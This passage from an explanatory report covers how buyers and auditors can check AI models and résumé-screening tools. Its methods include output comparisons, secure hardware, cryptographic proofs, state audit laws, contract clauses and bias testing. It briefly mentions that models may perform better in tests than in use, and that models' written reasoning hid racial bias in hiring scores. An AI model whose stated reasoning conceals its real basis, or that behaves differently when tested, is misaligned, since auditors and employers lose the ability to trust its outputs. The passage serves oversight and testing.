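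A buyer can also compare the served model's outputs with the audited model's. Language models give varying answers to the same question, so one different answer doesn't show that the models differ, and the buyer has to compare many. If the audited model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and the served model does so 60% of the time, the buyer needs about 360 answers from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

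*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied a more general comparison to services that offered Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes those models' weights, so the researchers could run the originals themselves. They found that 11 of 31 services gave answers that differed statistically from the originals' answers. Such a difference may be harmless, for example if a provider has compressed the model to save money, but it means that test results for the original may not apply to the service.

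If a model's weights are secret, the buyer can check whether it has changed since an audit only by comparing its current answers with a sample saved at the time. This comparison will probably miss rare changes. If an update affects one answer in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including an affected answer.

Secure hardware gives stronger evidence. A secure processor runs software in a protected area and signs a fingerprint of what it has loaded. If an auditor recorded the fingerprint of the tested model, the buyer can compare the two to check that the provider is running the same model, because changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that using this feature on Nvidia's H100 chips slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. But the provider has to offer the feature, and the buyer has to trust the chipmaker and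 the security of the data centre. In 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that secret keys could be extracted from such processors with equipment that cost under $1,000, though the attack required physical access to the machine.

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them, and then proves mathematically that a given answer came from running those weights on a given input. These proofs take a lot of computation. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to produce one for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading models. At that speed, a provider could prove a few randomly chosen answers but not every reply in a conversation.

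All these methods can prove at most that a buyer is using the same model that an evaluator tested, such as the version of Mythos 5 that AISI tested.

### What state laws will add

Outside testing before release still depends largely on the developer's consent. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic for the first time released a model without giving it to AISI beforehand. The company initially offered the model only to American organisations. AISI later included Mythos 5.1 in its October report, so it was able to test the model after release.

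California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks that explain how they assess and manage severe risks. The developers must also report serious safety incidents. The frameworks let outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises, but the evidence about that conduct still comes mostly from the company.

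Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much of the California and New York model, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It goes further by requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028 (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from companies' own reports to independent verification.

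Under the Illinois law, developers hire their own auditors, though these must be independent third parties (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Plants in Gujarat also hired their own auditors, and that arrangement did the most obvious damage there. The Illinois law does more than New York City's bias-audit law to address access. BillTrack50's *IL SB0315* lists rules on access and reporting among the law's provisions. A developer that must admit an auditor loses the option to refuse, which it has with AISI.

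The audit will cover the developer's compliance, which is narrower than the safety of its models. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists what a framework must address, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and third-party evaluations. The list doesn't include whether a chatbot treats job applicants fairly or summarises a patient's record correctly. The law applies only to large developers of frontier (most advanced) models, so it won't require an audit of a small vendor that builds a hiring tool on such a model.

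### Proposals for frontier audits

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, wants audits to cover more than compliance. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose giving outside auditors deep access to non-public information so they can check developers' safety and security claims. The auditors would examine each developer's practices as well as its models.

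The proposal grades audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from examining particular systems over a limited period to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Buyers could tell from a published level how thorough an audit was, which they can't tell from the word "audited". Casper and colleagues demand that auditors disclose their access and methods because readers can't interpret a result without them, and a published level would also meet that demand.

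The higher levels would be expensive and would require developers to reveal secrets that rivals and foreign governments want. Deeper access also can't yet show whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave as well in use. AISI had the developers' cooperation and read the models' full written reasoning, but still couldn't tell how much of the newer Claude models' improvement was real.

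## What a buyer can ask for and test itself

A buyer can test a tool on its own applicants, though few buyers will get the access that AISI had to Mythos 5. It has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. Suppose an insurer receives 1,200 applications a year for customer-service jobs, half from men and half from women, and interviews about 10% of applicants. A vendor offers it a tool that uses a language model to rank résumés against the job posting.

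### Documents to request before buying

The insurer should ask for the whole audit report and for the auditor's contract, which shows who set the scope and who could edit the findings. It should also ask for the other documents in this table.

| Document | What it can establish | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Full audit report and the auditor's contract | What the auditor tested and who chose the tests | The vendor sends only a summary or a "pass" |
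| Source and dates of the test data | Whether the results describe real applicants | Someone invented the data or pooled it from unnamed employers |
| Results for each job, with numbers of applicants | Whether groups pass at similar rates for work like the insurer's | The report combines all jobs, or uses only the median as a cut-off |
| Number of applicants of unknown race or sex, and the share selected | How far the true ratios could be from the published ones | Unknown applicants outnumber known ones |
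| Version tested and a list of changes since | Whether the audit covers the tool now on sale | The vendor has since replaced the underlying model |
| Study of job relevance | Whether people with high scores do the job better | The study covers another job, or compares scores only with recruiters' opinions |

Results for customer-service jobs at a 10% cut-off would be the most useful. The vendor may truthfully reply that it can't calculate them because its contracts bar it from using customers' records, as Workday says its own do. The insurer can then ask to speak to a customer that hires for similar jobs. If the vendor has test results but withholds them as legally privileged, the insurer knows only that it must do its own tests.

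The insurer should give up the study of job relevance last, because it would need the study to defend a tool that turned out to have an adverse impact.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 cover

A vendor may offer certificates instead of these documents. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, may cover only part of the company, so the insurer should check that its stated scope includes the résumé tool. A vendor can be certified regardless of its tool's impact ratio. But the standard requires the vendor to assess how its AI could affect people, and the insurer would learn more from that assessment than from the certificate.

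In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls over its systems and data, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security. The vendor chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or "processing integrity", which means the system processes data completely, accurately and on time. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period of months.

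A tool that applied the same biased formula correctly to every applicant could meet the criteria for processing integrity, the category that sounds closest to fairness. A good Type 2 report is still useful because the insurer's own tests will depend on the vendor's logs and version records.

Sellers would like buyers to rely more on such documents. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the US government, made this case in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), its response to draft contract terms for AI from the General Services Administration (GSA), a federal purchasing agency. It asked the GSA to accept SOC 2 reports and certificates for ISO 27001, an information security standard, as proof that a contractor had vetted its AI suppliers. These documents address data protection, the draft's main subject, but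 not its rules about bias and truthfulness.

### Rights to write into the contract

The insurer could borrow terms from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). The text is voluntary, written for public bodies, and does not represent the Commission's official position. Private companies can adapt it clause by clause, according to JD Supra's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*. The Commission also offers a light version for lower-risk systems, but IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* notes that only the high-risk version has detailed audit terms.

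Under the high-risk clauses, the buyer may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification. The supplier must provide information, allow staff interviews and open its premises. The buyer, not the supplier, chooses and pays any independent auditor. The buyer also pays a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs, unless the audit finds a breach, and may publish the audit's conclusions.

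These audits check whether the supplier has kept its promises, so the contract needs promises that an auditor can measure. The clauses require the supplier to test the system against measures and thresholds fixed beforehand, and to do so in the buyer's own environment if asked. But they leave the required accuracy levels blank. The insurer could add a minimum impact ratio of 0.8 between men and women at its 10% cut-off, and specify how many applicants are needed for a check and what happens if the tool fails.

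The supplier must also keep automatic logs and hand them over when the contract ends. The clauses make real-time access optional, but the insurer should insist on some access during the contract, because it can't carry out a yearly review without the logs. For every application, it needs a record of the job, the score, the version of the tool and the recruiter's decision. Owning the data, as Workday's customers do, doesn't help if the vendor never recorded which version produced a score.

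The GSA's clause is more specific about changes to the model. It took effect on 19 October 2026 and applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends the clause's structure to private buyers. Before replacing a model, the contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to let the government use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The government may run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may also suspend use at any time.

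If the contractor identifies a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the output less truthful, it must report the change within seven days. A vendor that never tests for bias may therefore never have anything to report. The insurer could close this gap by requiring the vendor to run an agreed set of tests before every change.

The insurer also needs the right to share its results with other customers. Without that right, a confidentiality clause could prevent joint testing.

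### Whether vendors accept such terms

The history of the GSA's clause suggests that many sellers resist these terms. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to provide tools for the government's tests. A revised draft in June stated that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes this as an apparent response to industry concerns. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections to that draft, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). The final clause requires only that contractors use their "best efforts" to provide the testing tools.

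The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said that most contractors build on or use someone else's model. It said the major model providers offer standard, non-negotiable terms and don't sign assurances for individual contracts. It added that contractors can't make these providers give notice of changes, and often learn of one only if the provider publishes release notes.

The association was lobbying for lighter duties, but the final clause partly reflects its argument. As Zava explains, if another company decides to retire the model, the contractor must tell the government within five business days of hearing about it and use its best efforts to provide access to the replacement.

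A single employer is therefore unlikely to get firm guarantees from a large model developer. The résumé vendor has more control over its own product, and can pin the model version and rerun agreed tests before switching to another. A vendor that sells mainly to employers may also be more willing to negotiate than a developer with millions of users. The GSA's experience is weak evidence about such a vendor's willingness to negotiate, since the GSA's clause covers language models in general.

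### What the law requires vendors to disclose

European lawmakers have postponed the rules that would help the insurer most. The EU AI Act treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk, and the duties for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed those duties. They will now apply to employment screening from 2 December 2027, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

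From then on, vendors must give buyers instructions for use that state the tool's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. The Act also requires a fuller technical file, but mainly for regulators. The Commission's model clauses require the supplier to give the buyer its technical documentation, including signed and dated test reports and the measures it used to check for discriminatory effects.

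In Colorado, a law covering employment decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, lists what vendors must give buyers:

- the tool's intended uses and known limitations
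- the categories of data used to train it
- instructions for appropriate use and human review
- notice of material updates

The list does not include pass rates by race or sex. Vendors also do not have to disclose trade secrets, as Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains. The law voids contract terms that would protect a party from liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination, so the insurer could not shift that liability to the vendor by contract.

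Connecticut requires vendors to give employers "all information" they need to comply with the state's new law on AI in employment. Fisher Phillips' *Connecticut Employers Need to Prepare for New Workplace AI Law* says the rules on vendors and employers began on 1 October 2026, but Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* ties the vendor's duty to tools in use on or after 1 October 2027. Both may be right if the rules took effect in 2026 but cover only tools in use from October 2027. An employer buying now would be safer writing the duty into its contract.

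Connecticut also gives employers a reason to test. Courts and agencies there may consider an employer's efforts to prevent bias, although testing does not guarantee protection, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5*.

### Paired résumés

The insurer can begin with a paired test, in which résumés differ only in a signal of race or sex, as in Webster's test of chatbots. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) describe an early example with language models in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They used a public records request to get applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, and kept those from the 801 applicants who had both a résumé and a video interview.

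The researchers changed names, pronouns and other cues to make eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. Eight language models then rated each version from 1 to 5. The researchers also checked whether the models recognised the intended race and sex, and in most cases the models did so more than 90% of the time.

The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. The pattern persisted in repeat tests of one model, GPT-3.5, with different instructions, with an explicit request to follow anti-discrimination rules, and with résumés alone. These models are now out of date, so the study is more useful as a guide to method than as evidence about current products.

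The ratings of the real applicants were much harder to interpret. If only a score of 5 counted as a pass, GPT-3.5 favoured Black and Hispanic applicants over white ones, but if a 4 was enough, it favoured white applicants. The estimates were imprecise and, unlike in a paired test, differences in qualifications could have explained the gaps.

The result of a bias test can depend on how realistic the task is. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions against bias stopped working once the task included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. The models also picked up race from cues such as the applicant's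 college, and their written reasoning didn't reveal the bias.

The insurer should therefore run its test on the product it will use, with its own job posting, settings and cut-off. It should submit some résumés twice, unchanged, to see how much scores vary by chance. It should also remove a relevant qualification from some résumés and check that their scores fall.

A tool can pass a paired test and still disadvantage a group. If it deletes names before scoring, changing the name will not affect the score, but a postal code or career break still can. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the impact ratios changed little.

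### A silent trial on real applicants

The insurer can also run a silent trial, as hospitals did with sepsis alarms. The tool scores applicants, but recruiters don't see the scores and choose whom to interview as before. The insurer then applies its 10% cut-off to the stored scores and compares the tool's selection rates for men and women. It can make the same comparison for its recruiters' choices over that period to learn whether the tool would be an improvement.

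The trial can also give some evidence of whether the scores predict job performance. Recruiters who can't see the scores will probably hire some people whom the tool would have rejected, and the insurer can track how they perform. But if the insurer hires 30 people during the trial and finds a correlation of 0.2 between scores and performance, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.17 to 0.52.

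To compare racial groups, the insurer needs applicants to state their race, and data protection law may restrict collecting that information. The EU's 2026 amendments extend the legal basis for some processing of personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A European employer would need to check whether its trial qualifies.

### How many applicants a trial needs

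Before the trial, the insurer should calculate how many applicants it needs. A common standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of a given size, and a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none. The number needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' selection rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The insurer receives 600 applications a year from each sex, so it would need to wait this long:

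| Selection rates | Impact ratio | Applicants needed in each group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.8 | About 385 | 8 months |
| 10% and 8% | 0.8 | About 3,200 | More than 5 years |
| 10% and 5% | 0.5 | About 430 | 9 months |

The first two rows have the same impact ratio, but the second needs more than eight times as many applicants because its rates differ by only two percentage points. At its real cut-off, the insurer could detect a very unfair tool within a year but would probably miss a moderately unfair one. If the true rates were 10% and 8%, a one-year trial would have only about a 23% chance of finding a significant difference. Finding no significant difference would therefore be weak evidence that the tool is fair.

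The insurer may be able to get a larger sample by running the tool on applications from earlier years, if privacy law and the insurer's promises to those applicants allow it. It may already know how well the people it hired did in the job. But old results are less useful if the job or the applicants have changed.

A paired test needs fewer résumés than an unpaired one because it compares each résumé with itself. Suppose the insurer submits 400 résumés under both a man's and a woman's name. The tool passes 30 of them only under the man's name and 12 only under the woman's, and treats the rest the same. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The gap in pass rates is 4.5 percentage points. If about half of all applicants passed, an unpaired test would need about 1,900 applicants of each sex to detect a gap that small with 80% power.

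### Options for small buyers

Employers with too few applicants to test a tool alone can pool their results. Six employers of the insurer's size, hiring for similar jobs with the same tool and settings, would have 3,600 applicants of each sex in a year. They should also look at each employer's results separately, because pooling can hide gaps. They could also share the cost of a paired test or of an auditor they choose together.

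Small buyers can also benefit from a larger buyer's bargaining power. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement suggested that the GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading model companies and publish a list of those it accepts, so that each contractor wouldn't have to negotiate alone. A trade association could do the same for employers.

The insurer could also limit the tool to suggesting an order for reading résumés, without letting it reject anyone. This protects applicants only if recruiters read the résumés at the bottom. If the tool does reject people, recruiters can check a random sample of its rejections without seeing the scores. Suppose it rejects 1,080 of the 1,200 applicants and recruiters check 108 of those rejections. If they find 15 people they would have interviewed, the tool is probably turning away about 150 such people a year.

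The insurer can also decline the tool. It receives about 23 applications a week, and spending five minutes reading each would take 100 hours a year. That may well cost less than buying the tool and testing it properly. Declining is the sensible choice if the vendor has no evidence of job relevance and won't allow testing. An employer with tens of thousands of applicants has more to gain from a tool and enough applicants to test it.

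### The yearly review

If the insurer buys the tool, it should repeat its checks every year and before any change of model. It can recalculate the selection rates for each job from the logs, and combine several years' results if the tool and its settings haven't changed. It can also rerun its saved paired résumés on each new version before using that version on real applicants.

The insurer should keep these résumés and its scoring method on its own systems, because vendors can retire both models and testing tools. Zava reports that on 30 September 2026 Anthropic told developers it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 61 days, on 30 November. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation tools to shut down the same day. A company that used that Claude model and tested it with OpenAI's tools would have had to replace both at once.

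Before each review, the insurer should write down which results would make it stop using the tool, for example an impact ratio below 0.8 with a statistically significant gap, or a clear effect of the name in the paired test. If it decides after seeing the results, it will be tempted to explain away a bad one.
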